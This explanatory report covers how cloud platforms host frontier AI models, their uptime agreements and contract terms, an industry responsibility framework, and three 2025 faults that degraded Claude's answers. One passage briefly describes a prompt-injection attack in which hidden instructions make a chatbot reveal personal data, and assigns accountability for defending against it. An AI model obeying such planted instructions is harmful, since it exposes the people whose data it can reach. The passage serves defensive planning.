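# Cloud Providers' Responsibilities for the AI Models They Host

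## How clouds host frontier models and who runs each part

A cloud provider rents out computing power from very large data centres. The three largest are Amazon (whose cloud business is Amazon Web Services, or AWS), Microsoft (Azure) and Google (Google Cloud). All three also sell access to frontier AI models, the most capable models of the day, through managed model services. These platforms offer many models through one interface, so customers do not have to run the machines themselves. Amazon's platform is Bedrock, Microsoft's is Foundry, and Google's is Agent Platform, which was called Vertex AI until 2026. Some of the models come from the cloud provider itself, but many come from a separate developer, the company that trained the model, such as Anthropic (Claude) or OpenAI (GPT).

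This separation makes responsibility hard to place. A bank that uses Claude through Bedrock buys the service from Amazon and calls Amazon's support staff when something breaks, although it usually has to accept Anthropic's terms of use as well. Anthropic trained and tested Claude, so it knows how the model should answer, but it cannot see the bank's prompts or log in to the Amazon servers that process them. If the answers get worse, the bank may notice the problem without having either Anthropic's expertise or access to Amazon's machines. General guidance on cloud computing is not much help here. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud*, for instance, lists infrastructure, model hosting and platform-level safeguards as Microsoft's responsibility and holds customers accountable for how they apply AI, but it assigns nothing to the company that trained the model.

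### The path of a request

Suppose the bank's software sends a question to Claude on Bedrock. The prompt travels over an encrypted connection to an endpoint, the network address where a host (the company whose platform the customer calls) offers the model. AWS first checks the request's digital signature or key and whether the account may use that model. The bank is responsible for deciding which employees and programs hold credentials and for keeping those credentials safe.

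AWS rations access because many customers want the same chips at once. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* describes two systems. One endpoint gives each account fixed quotas of requests and tokens (words or pieces of words) per minute. On the other, a scheduler shares out the available capacity and may briefly queue a request.

Next, the host routes the request by choosing which servers will handle it. This choice is partly geographical. With a "global" endpoint, the host can send the request to any region with spare capacity. *Claude at scale on Google Cloud* (Larbi and Nardini, 2026) gives the example of traffic moving from a region in the central United States to one in western Europe when the American region runs short of capacity. Customers who must keep data in one place can choose a regional endpoint instead. On Amazon Bedrock, this costs 10 percent more, according to Anthropic's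 *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*.

Routing also has to pick a pool of servers with the right configuration, such as servers for very long prompts. The developer's code can affect this choice even on another company's cloud. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which covers faults that degraded Claude in 2025, describes an error in the company's own routing logic that sent some short prompts to servers for long ones. The error also affected requests on Bedrock and Google Cloud.

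The chosen server is almost always shared, processing many customers' requests at the same time. Chips spend much of their time fetching a model's parameters from memory, so fetching them for a single request is wasteful. Serving software therefore runs several customers' requests through the model together, which engineers call batching, while keeping each customer's text separate. Batch size can affect how a chip carries out its arithmetic, and Anthropic traced one of its 2025 faults to an operation that went wrong only at certain batch sizes. Customers normally cannot see or control the batch, but they can pay for reserved capacity to keep their requests away from public traffic, an option that Google sells for Claude.

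The computation multiplies the prompt, converted to numbers, by the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training produced. Claude's weights do not fit on one chip, so Anthropic spreads them over tens of chips or more. Anthropic deploys Claude on three kinds of hardware (Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs). Each kind needs its own optimizations and a compiler to translate the model's mathematics into instructions for the chip. The optimizations, compilers, routing code and sampling code make up the serving stack.

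A common way to save memory at this stage is quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory the weights take up, but it rounds every number more coarsely and can change the model's answers. The developer of a closed model normally chooses the precision before it hands over its software, but a host that serves a model with published weights can choose it without the developer.

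The computation produces a probability for every token that could come next. Sampling then picks one token at random, in proportion to those probabilities. The code first discards unlikely candidates to avoid nonsense. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to at least a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999 for Claude. If four candidates have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25, 0.045 and 0.005, a threshold of 0.99 keeps the top three, which sum to 0.995, and drops the last. The server adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. A small mistake in this code can spoil an answer even when the weights are intact.

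Safeguards act at several points. Developers train their models to refuse some requests. Classifiers, which are programs separate from the model, score prompts and replies for signs of harm and can block an exchange or flag it for review. Because they are separate, a company can offer the same model with or without them. AWS (2026), for example, describes Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of customers can use, as Claude Fable 5 without the safety classifiers. AWS also runs its own abuse detection, and customers can add a configurable filter called Guardrails. Guardrails works on only one of Bedrock's two endpoints, so a customer who moves an application to the other endpoint loses the filter even though the model is the same.

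Finally, the host logs the call and returns the reply, often piece by piece as the model produces it. Customers can monitor their traffic with AWS's tools, and Anthropic recommends that they keep activity logs for at least 30 days. Whether AWS also keeps the text of prompts and replies depends on the model and the customer's retention settings.

### Four hosting arrangements

Control over these steps varies with the way a company hosts the model. Four arrangements are common.

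| Arrangement | Example | Who holds the weights | Who can see prompts | Who installs fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud serves another company's closed model | Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS runs a copy that Anthropic supplies | No staff by default; AWS in some flagged cases | AWS |
| A developer runs its own service through a cloud | Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
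| A cloud serves an open-weight model | DeepSeek V3.2 on Amazon Bedrock | Anyone who downloads them; AWS runs a copy | No staff by default; AWS in some flagged cases | AWS |
| A cloud serves its own model | Amazon Nova on AWS | Amazon | Depends on Amazon's terms for the service | Amazon |

Bedrock keeps Claude's developer, Anthropic, strictly separate from its host, AWS. *Data protection*, part of AWS's Bedrock manual, explains that after a developer delivers its model, AWS copies the developer's software into a separate account for that developer in each region. AWS's Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts. Developers cannot enter them, so they have no access to logs, prompts or replies.

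AWS also restricts its own staff's access. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, the engine that runs models on Bedrock has no remote login tools and accepts only signed and verified software updates. This "zero operator access" has exceptions. Under the terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may have people review flagged traffic from Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and it may review apparent child sexual abuse images whichever model the customer uses.

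So Anthropic can write a fix for Claude, but AWS has to let it into Bedrock, which can take time. Anthropic began deploying its fix for the 2025 routing error on September 4 and had finished on its own platforms and Google Cloud by September 16, but the Bedrock rollout was still under way when Anthropic published its account. Anthropic does not explain the lag, and the episode came before AWS introduced Mantle, so it is weak evidence about how quickly fixes arrive today. A signed update can still give wrong answers, because the signature only shows that someone approved the code.

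How much customer data a model's developer can see is partly a commercial choice. Amazon (2026) advertises that customers can use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock without agreeing to share data with OpenAI. Google also handles provisioning, load balancing and failover for Claude on its platform, but it requires customers of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share their prompts and replies with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, a condition it attributes to Anthropic. AWS stores and processes the text it retains from Fable 5 without passing it on. Anthropic can therefore investigate misuse of Fable 5 directly on Google Cloud but not on AWS.

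Claude Platform on AWS looks similar to Bedrock on an invoice but works differently. AWS (2026) made it generally available on May 11, 2026, and states that Anthropic operates it and processes customer data outside AWS's security boundary. AWS handles sign-in and billing. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains that the AWS region a customer selects determines only which gateway receives the request. The model may run elsewhere, including on Anthropic's primary cloud, unless the customer specifies a geography. Every reply carries two identification numbers, one for AWS's support staff and one for Anthropic's, which suggests that a customer may have to contact both companies to trace a fault. The service has its own pool of capacity, so a customer can switch to it when Bedrock is down, or to Bedrock when it is down.

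Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists two options, "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic". The labels refer to whose infrastructure the model runs on, not who operates the service. Anthropic operates it in both cases and reviews the content that its safety systems flag. Microsoft confirms that for Claude on Azure, Anthropic runs the inference (the computation of answers), processes the data and provides the service level agreement (the contractual promise of a level of service).

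Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a cloud provider can run it without the developer's involvement. AWS added six such models to Bedrock in February 2026, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). AWS runs them on Mantle without further help from the companies that trained them. The customer may then have little recourse against anyone but the host. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, when Microsoft itself serves a third-party model, the model's licence determines the developer's accountability for the model and its outputs. Open-weight licences commonly disclaim any warranty. One advantage of published weights is that outsiders can run the model themselves and compare their results with the host's.

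When a cloud serves its own model, such as Amazon's Nova or Google's Gemini, one company has the weights, the machines and the knowledge of how the model should behave, so it can write and install a fix without asking anyone. But its engineers cannot necessarily read every conversation. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* rules out human review of prompts and outputs for models that customers build with Nova Forge, Amazon's customization service, and run on its SageMaker platform. Google's standard terms are looser and allow it to log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days and have authorized employees assess them. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default.

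### Availability, quality and safe behaviour

Different failures in a hosted model require different evidence and often different people to fix them. The most visible failure is a loss of availability, the share of requests or time for which a service responds without an error. Customers see error messages or get no reply, and both they and the host can count the failures. Cloud contracts commonly offer service credits when availability falls short, and much of the hosts' engineering aims to limit such failures. For example, AWS promises in *OpenAI models and Codex on Amazon Bedrock are now generally available* that a request will resume where it left off if a machine fails partway through.

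Degradation, a fall in the quality of answers while the service still responds normally, is harder to observe because error counts and response times may look fine. Detecting it requires knowing what the model would have answered on a healthy server, and even a healthy server's answers vary because of random sampling. Anthropic's experience in 2025 suggests that expertise alone is not enough. Its routine evaluations missed the problems that users were reporting, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic has no access to customers' conversations on Bedrock, so diagnosis there depends even more on what customers choose to report and on what AWS can measure without reading the text.

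Safe behaviour includes refusing dangerous requests and staying within the limits that the model's developer and customer have set. A model can fail at this while the service is up and the answers are excellent, for example by giving working instructions for a cyberattack when it should have refused. An overcautious classifier can also block legitimate work, making a safe service less useful. Uptime figures reveal neither problem, and an ordinary accuracy test may miss both. Finding them requires trying to make the model misbehave before release, or reviewing some real prompts and replies afterwards. Zero operator access and zero data retention (not storing prompts and answers once the service has replied) restrict that review.

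## What contracts and industry frameworks assign to the cloud provider

A cloud provider's firmest promises about a hosted model are in its service level agreement (SLA), which sets an uptime target and a credit for missing it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have SLAs for hosted models. They cover availability and, in some cases, speed, but not the quality of the answers. The general terms for Claude on Bedrock disclaim any warranty that the answers are accurate. Industry groups have tried to settle what the contracts leave open with voluntary frameworks that divide responsibility for AI systems among the companies involved.

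### What counts as downtime

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) commits the company to "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep Bedrock available 99.9 percent of the time, each month and in each region. AWS measures availability by calculating the share of a customer's requests that did not fail in each five-minute interval, then averaging those shares over the month. An interval with no requests counts as 100 percent. A request counts as failed only if it returns a "500 error code", which signals an internal server fault. Read literally, this excludes other codes such as 503, which means that a service is temporarily unavailable.

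Microsoft (2025) uses a similar method in the December 1, 2025 edition of its SLA for online services, but with one-minute intervals and a broader definition of errors that includes all codes in the 500s. It also promises 99.9 percent uptime, but only for "Azure Direct Models", Microsoft's label for models that it sells itself. Claude is not one of them, since Anthropic provides the SLA for Claude on Azure.

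Google measures downtime by time instead of by requests. Under Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last modified on June 30, 2026, downtime begins only when more than 5 percent of valid requests fail for at least five minutes in a row. Google promises 99.5 percent uptime, or 95 percent for models "designated for shorter availability". The 95 percent tier does not appear in the May 19, 2026 edition, titled *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)*. Both editions name only the two methods for calling Gemini, so any uptime promise for customers who use Claude on Google's platform would have to be in another document.

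| | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry | Google Agent Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime promised | 99.9% per region | 99.9% | 99.5%, or 95% for some models |
| What counts against it | Requests that return a 500 error | Requests that return an error code, such as any in the 500s | Five or more consecutive minutes with over 5% server errors |
| Credit on the monthly bill | 10% below 99.9%; 25% below 99%; 100% below 95% | 10% below 99.9%; 25% below 99% | 10% below 99.5%; 25% below 99%; 50% below 95% |
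| Deadline for a claim | End of the second billing cycle after the incident | 60 days after the incident | 30 days after the customer becomes eligible |
| Models covered | Models available on Bedrock | Azure Direct Models, Standard tier | Gemini |

These definitions can matter more than the headline percentages. If 4 percent of a customer's requests fail steadily all month, AWS and Microsoft would calculate 96 percent uptime and owe a 25 percent credit. Google would record no downtime, because the error rate never passes 5 percent. Google's method is more generous to customers in a short, partial outage. If 10 percent of requests fail for an hour, Google counts the whole hour as downtime, while AWS and Microsoft count the equivalent of six minutes.

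Averaging over idle time also favours the host. A company might use a model for one hour each night to process the day's documents. If half of its requests failed every night, AWS and Microsoft would still calculate uptime of about 97.9 percent, because the other 23 hours count as 100 percent uptime. The company would get a quarter of its bill back.

Customers also have to claim the credit themselves. AWS requires a support case with "SLA Credit Request" in the subject line, the availability for each affected five-minute interval, and logs of the errors. The credit reduces future bills and is normally the only remedy. Microsoft says it will not compensate customers for lost revenue or other indirect losses.

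All three companies exclude causes outside their reasonable control, which is common in cloud contracts. AWS also excludes problems caused by "underlying software that leads to repeated model crashes or an inoperable model", which is more surprising because a Bedrock customer does not install or maintain any of that software. AWS does not define the phrase, so it could arguably refuse a credit when a faulty release from the model's developer takes the service down.

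Customers who pay for reserved capacity do not necessarily get a stronger uptime commitment. AWS offers reserved Bedrock capacity for one or three months at a fixed price and "targets" 99.5 percent uptime for model responses, according to *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025). The SLA's figure is 99.9 percent, but the two may measure different things.

### An hour of errors and an hour of wrong answers

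A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a 99.9 percent uptime promise allows 43.2 minutes of downtime. Suppose a bank sends requests to Bedrock around the clock and spends $50,000 a month in one region. If every request returns a 500 error for one hour, uptime for the month falls to 99.86 percent and the bank can claim a $5,000 credit. Google's 99.5 percent promise allows 216 minutes of downtime, so a Gemini customer would get no credit for the same outage. A 95 percent threshold allows 36 hours.

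Now suppose that Bedrock replies to every request during that hour, but a fault in the serving stack makes the answers wrong. Each reply carries the success code 200, so uptime is 100 percent by AWS's definition. The bank gets no credit and pays the normal price for the wrong answers. Microsoft explicitly rules out such claims by excluding performance degradation "without actual service unavailability", unless the service has its own performance target. Microsoft's *How to read a service-level agreement (SLA)* states the general rule that the SLA does not cover a problem outside its written definition of downtime.

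The faults that degraded Claude in August and September 2025 showed that this can happen. *Your Cloud AI SLA Tells You Less Than You Think* (Dawson, 2026) argues that uptime is a reasonable measure for payroll software, which normally behaves the same from day to day, but a poor one for AI models. When a provider updates the model, the software around it or its default settings, an application that depends on the model may get worse without producing an error message. Dawson is a consultant who advises companies on cloud systems and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the wording of the SLAs supports the main point.

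Hosts have some reason to be cautious about guaranteeing a model's answers, because they could not keep a promise that every answer will be correct. Sampling makes answers vary even when nothing is wrong, customers disagree about what a good answer is, and a host that does not read prompts cannot judge the replies.

A narrower promise looks feasible, though. For customers who reserve capacity, Microsoft and Google already set targets for how fast a model generates text, in addition to counting errors. Google's target for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 60 tokens per second. Google checks the median speed in each five-minute interval and gives credits if too many intervals fall short. A host could treat quality similarly by running a fixed set of test questions every day and comparing the scores with those of a reference copy run by the developer. This would not catch every fault, but it would produce a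 number that both sides could put in a contract. For now, testing is up to customers. Google Cloud's *Use partner models* describes an evaluation service that they can use on models such as Claude.

### Who answers for the output

The terms for Claude on Bedrock come from two companies. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic as the seller of Claude and includes the August 18, 2025 version of the contract that customers accept by using the model. Anthropic provides the service and its outputs "as is" and does not promise that they are accurate, complete or free of errors. Customers must judge whether an output suits their purpose, including whether a person should review it, and must warn their own users to check factual claims before relying on them. Anthropic limits its liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months and excludes liability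 for lost profits.

AWS's own terms lead to much the same result. In its service terms of May 11, 2026, AWS treats whatever a customer generates with its AI services as the customer's content and other companies' models as "Third-Party Content". In its customer agreement, AWS (2026) makes customers responsible for their content, gives no warranty for third-party content, and caps its own liability at 12 months of payments for the service at fault. So if a bank uses Claude through Bedrock and Claude gives a client bad advice, the advice counts as the bank's content under the bank's contract with AWS. If the client sues AWS over the bank's use of the service, the bank has to defend AWS and cover its losses.

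People outside these contracts may also seek compensation from the cloud customer first. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), cites an airline whose chatbot contradicted its policy on bereavement fares. A Canadian court held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay the passenger $812.02. However, contracts cannot remove every liability to outsiders, and product liability law may apply to companies further up the supply chain.

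AWS and Anthropic do accept substantial liability for one flaw in a model's output, infringement of someone else's intellectual property. AWS will defend customers against such claims over output from a list of its own models and services, including Nova and Titan, and does not apply its usual liability cap. Claude is not on the list, but Anthropic's terms on Bedrock contain a similar promise, also outside the cap. Both companies attach conditions, but their promises show that disclaiming responsibility for output is partly a commercial decision. Vendors accept a risk when they can estimate it and customers insist on it, and so far they have not accepted the risk of wrong answers.

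Cloud providers sometimes sell models that other companies developed. AWS sells Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on Bedrock, but classes them as third-party content and refers customers to the licences that accompany the published weights. Qwen customers therefore get no warranty on their answers, even though they buy from the company that runs the models.

Microsoft similarly classes third-party models as "Non-Microsoft Products" in its terms for Azure Databricks, a data platform separate from Foundry.

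The contracts also place duties on the customer. AWS's responsible AI policy (2025), for example, forbids customers from using AI services, including third-party models, for deliberate disinformation or unlawful tracking.

### Notice before a model changes or disappears

A company that builds software around one version of a model needs time to test a replacement. AWS promises at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues a "material functionality" of a generally available service that the customer uses. For emergencies, intellectual property disputes and legal requirements, it promises only as much notice as is practicable. AWS does not explain whether one of the many models on Bedrock counts as a material functionality.

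Other clauses weaken the 12-month promise for Claude. Anthropic can end its contract with a Bedrock customer on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, or immediately if it reasonably believes that the law forbids it to provide the service. AWS can also end its agreement with a customer on 30 days' notice, or immediately if its relationship with a partner whose technology it uses ends. AWS can change or discontinue Claude Platform on AWS, the service that Anthropic operates itself, at any time, with notice only "where practicable". A cautious customer would plan for 30 days' notice or less.

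These are contractual minimums, and the actual schedule for retiring a model often appears in separate documentation, which the developer may control even when another company's cloud hosts the model. For example, Anthropic's *Claude on Vertex AI* refers customers of Google's platform to Anthropic's own page for the definitions of "deprecated" and "retired".

A model can start to behave differently while it stays available, and a retirement notice does not help with that. AWS reserves the right to change its services "from time to time" and promises advance notice only when it removes something material. That clause does not require AWS to warn customers before it installs a new compiler or changes how it batches requests. Dawson points out that customers who call a model by a general alias accept whatever version the vendor currently assigns to it. Requesting a fixed version avoids that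 problem, but the version number identifies only the model, so a change in the hardware or sampling code can still alter the answers.

SLA terms are somewhat more stable than the models. AWS and Microsoft promise 90 days' notice of changes that make an SLA worse for customers, and Microsoft keeps the SLA fixed during a subscription's initial term.

### From shared responsibility to five layers

Long before they hosted AI models, cloud providers divided security work with their customers under a "shared responsibility model". The provider secures the buildings, hardware and network. Who secures the rest depends on the type of service. A customer that rents a bare virtual machine has to secure the operating system and everything above it, while a customer that rents finished software mainly has to manage its own data and accounts. This model works well when there are two parties with a clear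 technical boundary between them.

Microsoft later adapted the idea to AI by dividing a system into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use that application. Amazon had not published its own AI version by May 2026, according to CoSAI. Microsoft's approach still divides responsibility between a provider and a customer, so it is less suited to Claude on Bedrock, where a third company trained the model.

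CoSAI, a project of the standards organization OASIS Open, published its framework on May 26, 2026 to deal with such cases. It has five layers:

1. Business and usage, which includes compliance with the rules of a particular industry.
2. Information, which includes data, identity and access.
3. Application, the software that calls the model.
4. Platform, the service that runs the model.
5. Model provider, the company that trained it.

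CoSAI's central rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. It borrows from a management technique in which one party is "accountable" for a result, another may be "responsible" for doing the work, and others only give support. Its matrix for the platform layer includes these assignments, among others for agent software and end users:

| Activity | Model developer | Cloud or platform provider | Application developer |
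|---|---|---|---|
| Model safety and security systems | Accountable | Support | Support |
| Model accountability and auditability | Accountable | Support | Responsible |
| Fine-tuning and customization | Accountable | Support | Responsible |
| AI compute infrastructure | Support | Accountable | Support |

The cloud provider is accountable for the machines, and the model developer is accountable for the model's safety and for making it possible to audit. CoSAI gives the example of a prompt injection attack, in which someone gets a chatbot to reveal personal data by hiding instructions in text it reads. The model developer is accountable for the model's susceptibility to the attack, the cloud provider for isolating customers from one another, the application developer for input checks and access controls, and the organization that deployed the chatbot for deciding which data it could reach.

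The framework also separates the party that serves the model, by running the software that delivers answers, from the model's developer and the provider of the physical infrastructure. The serving party's duties include checking that the model is intact when it loads and while it runs, and monitoring outputs for safety and unintended disclosures. This distinction fits the industry well. On Bedrock, AWS both provides the infrastructure and serves the model. For Claude on Azure, Microsoft provides the infrastructure and Anthropic serves the model.

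The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, another industry body, is more detailed. Version 1.1 distinguishes five roles and contains 247 control objectives, which state what an organization should have in place. It works better than CoSAI's framework for checking a supplier point by point, but less well for deciding which supplier to ask. Microsoft's three layers are the simplest of the three approaches and the easiest to explain to a new customer.

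### Does anyone have to follow the frameworks?

CoSAI's framework is not binding. OASIS Open labels it a "Non-Standards Track" document, and CoSAI leaves enforcement, liability and remedies to laws and contracts. CoSAI advises customers to specify the consequences of a failure in their supplier agreements. A large bank may be able to negotiate such provisions, especially where financial rules require certain terms in supplier contracts, but a small company that accepts standard terms online probably cannot.

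Contributors to the CoSAI framework include people from Cisco, Intel and Meta, and its reviewers include people from Google, Amazon and Anthropic. These companies know the technology, and the framework describes their duties. But none of the company affiliations listed is a bank, hospital or other business that mainly buys AI services. Nothing in the text shows that suppliers weakened it, and it gives them substantial duties, but customers might have asked for more on compensation or access to evidence.

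CoSAI applies its rule of one accountable party less consistently in its broader tables than in its detailed matrices. The matrices cover 17 activities and mark exactly one party "accountable" for each. One of the broader tables lists the customer's role in each of the five layers under four types of service, and 11 of its 20 entries are "shared". For managed platforms, the category in which CoSAI places Bedrock, the customer shares three of the five layers with the provider.

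Most of CoSAI's "shared" entries can be explained by the fact that a layer contains many activities, so two companies can share it while each is accountable for different parts. That does not explain a later table, whose "Accountable Party" column names two parties for each of the information, application and platform layers. For the platform layer, they are the cloud provider and the model developer. A customer whose model has started giving poor answers would find both companies listed and no rule for deciding which one is accountable.

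The serving role should determine who is accountable in such a case, but CoSAI's matrices have no column for that role. CoSAI lists duties for the company that serves the model but does not expressly make it accountable for any activity. Suppose a compiler error on Bedrock corrupts Claude's answers. AWS is accountable if the error counts as a fault in the compute infrastructure. Anthropic is accountable if it counts as a failure of the model's safety or auditability, even though Anthropic cannot log in to the servers where the fault occurred. The framework supports either reading. It is also unclear how far CoSAI meant to cover wrong answers, since it places safety and hallucinations (plausible but false statements by a model) outside the scope of its work.

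### Evidence that suppliers have done their part

Another criticism of responsibility frameworks is that they assign duties without audited evidence that anyone performs them. Even when a cloud provider accepts the duties a matrix assigns to it, a customer may have no way to check that it performs them.

CoSAI partly anticipates this criticism. It requires verifiable evidence for each assignment, including policies, technical records, logs, test results and third-party statements, and provides details in a companion workbook. A customer should ask a cloud provider for at least a SOC 2 Type II report (an independent auditor's examination of whether a company's controls worked over a period of time), a summary of penetration tests and the provider's deadlines for handling incidents. This is a reasonable answer to the criticism as it applies to platform security.

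The minimum evidence from a developer consists of documents about the model and its training data, tests for bias, the results of red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave) and a list of software components. These can be valuable, but a developer can produce all of them without an outside auditor. They also describe the model as the developer tested it, which may not be how it behaves months later on another company's servers. A SOC 2 report does not normally fill that gap, because it covers a company's controls, not the quality of a model's answers.

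CoSAI expects platform providers to notify customers of incidents and to define how quickly they will respond. These response deadlines may be the most useful item on CoSAI's list. The uptime SLAs for Bedrock and Gemini set deadlines only for claiming and issuing credits, not for handling incidents.

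## The three faults that degraded Claude in August and September 2025

In August and early September 2025, three separate faults made some of Claude's answers worse while the service kept replying normally. On September 17, Anthropic published a technical account with more detail about its infrastructure than usual. The account gives separate figures for Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform (then called Vertex AI), which show how differently one fault can affect customers of different hosts.

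Some users had suspected Anthropic of deliberately serving a worse model to save money. Anthropic denied this and wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Some of the symptoms, such as Thai words in English answers, look more like the result of engineering errors than of a cheaper model.

### Short prompts on long-context servers

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic was preparing to offer a window of 1 million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4, its mid-sized model at the time, and had configured separate servers for it. On August 5, a routing error began sending some short requests to those servers, affecting about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing (the way the system spreads requests over servers) unintentionally sent many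 more short requests to them. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

Anthropic does not explain why short prompts did worse on these servers. Some open-weight models are known to have a similar problem. To handle long texts, the serving software rescales the numbers that encode each token's position. If it applies the same scaling to every prompt, answers to short prompts can get worse. Whether Claude works this way is not public.

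Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. A few users could therefore get a long run of poor answers even if the average rate of misrouting was low. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

The cloud platforms had far less misrouting. On Bedrock it began on August 12 and peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. AWS News Feed (2025), a site that collects AWS announcements, dates the launch of Sonnet 4's larger context window on Bedrock to the same day, which suggests the fault arrived with the new servers. On Vertex AI, misrouting affected fewer than 0.0004 percent of requests between August 27 and September 16. A company sending 100,000 Sonnet 4 requests a day would have had about 180 misrouted at Bedrock's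 peak rate, and fewer than one on Vertex AI.

Bedrock received the fix last. Anthropic later said the rollout there finished on September 18, at least two days after its own platforms and Vertex AI had the fix. The fault could therefore have affected Bedrock customers for up to 37 days, although at a much lower rate than on Anthropic's own service.

Anthropic wrote the routing logic, so it was in the best position to prevent the error, for instance by checking which servers received short requests before and after each change. AWS, which describes itself as the operator of the inference stack on Bedrock, had a chance to detect the error there. It could have done so without reading any prompts, by counting requests whose length didn't match the type of server that handled them. But AWS would have needed to know which requests belonged on which servers, and neither company has published how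 much of that design Anthropic shared.

### Corrupted token probabilities

On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured the Google-made TPU chips used for its own service. A setting meant to speed up the software occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear in that context. Some users who asked a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply. Others got code with obvious syntax errors.

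Top-p sampling, which filters out unlikely tokens, could not stop this because it relies on the probabilities it receives. Suppose a Thai word should have a probability of one in a billion. The filter would normally remove it, but if the fault raises the probability to 0.3, the filter keeps the word and the sampler will pick it about three times in ten. Once the word is in the text, Claude has to continue from it.

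The corruption affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest models, from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change. It did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI. In *Anthropic status*, the software developer Willison (2025) cited an earlier notice in which Anthropic said the problem with the two Opus models had lasted 56.5 hours. This was apparently the same episode.

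Anthropic was fairly clearly responsible in this case, because it deployed the misconfiguration on a service it ran itself. It could also have detected the problem automatically. A program can look for Thai characters in replies to English questions, or check whether generated code is valid, without anyone reading a customer's conversation. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

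### The workaround that hid a compiler fault

The compiler fault's history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic discovered that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Temperature controls the randomness of sampling, and at zero the model should always choose the most probable token. Engineers added a workaround.

The cause was a mismatch in rounding. Claude computes the probabilities of the next token in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant decimal digits. The part of the TPU that handles these calculations works natively in fp32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven. By default, XLA, Google's compiler for the chip, may therefore run some operations in 32 bits to save time, even when the program specifies 16. As a result, two operations that should have identified the same token as most probable could use differently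 rounded numbers.

In a simplified example, two tokens have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008. A 32-bit operation chooses the first. The 16-bit format rounds both to about 0.4004, so a 16-bit operation may choose the second. If the next step relies on both operations having chosen the same token, the more probable one can drop out of consideration.

By August 2025, Anthropic's engineers had traced the problem to this compiler setting. They rewrote the sampling code, deployed the new version on August 26 and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in top-k selection, the step that finds the most probable tokens.

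A large model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens or more, and Claude's probabilities are spread over many chips, so an exact sort at every step takes time. Anthropic used a faster approximation that Google engineers had developed. The published method splits the candidates into groups, keeps the most probable one from each group and sorts only those. If the second and third most probable tokens fall into the same group, the third is lost. The documentation of JAX, a Google software library that offers the operation, gives a default target of returning 95 percent of the true top candidates. The errors are normally harmless because the most probable token is always kept.

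On TPUs, the compiled operation did not always behave this way. At certain batch sizes and with certain model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. The fault also came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Batch size depends partly on what other customers are sending, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. (Batching also causes small, ordinary variations in a healthy model's answers, which makes a fault like this harder to isolate.)

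Anthropic confirmed the fault on Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, and reversed the change there on September 4. Reports from Opus 3 users later matched the fault, so Anthropic reversed the change on that model on September 12. Engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change anyway. They later switched to exact top-k selection, which no longer reduced performance heavily as it once had, and moved some other operations to 32 bits. Anthropic also worked with Google's compiler team on a fix for the underlying fault.

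Google and Anthropic could both have done more to prevent the compiler fault. Roune, who led the software work on Google's third-generation TPU, concludes that approximate top-k evidently received too little testing, although Roune considers XLA's tests the most comprehensive of any AI compiler's. Roune ranks intermittent wrong answers as the worst kind of software fault, because they can escape testing and go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic could have run the approximate and exact methods on the same probabilities over a wide range of batch sizes and compared the results. This test would have needed no benchmark or customer data, but it would have had to include the right surrounding operations. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a related criticism from the software engineer Mike Hearn, who pointed out that Anthropic's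 published test for the fault only printed its results, whereas a proper automated test would check them.

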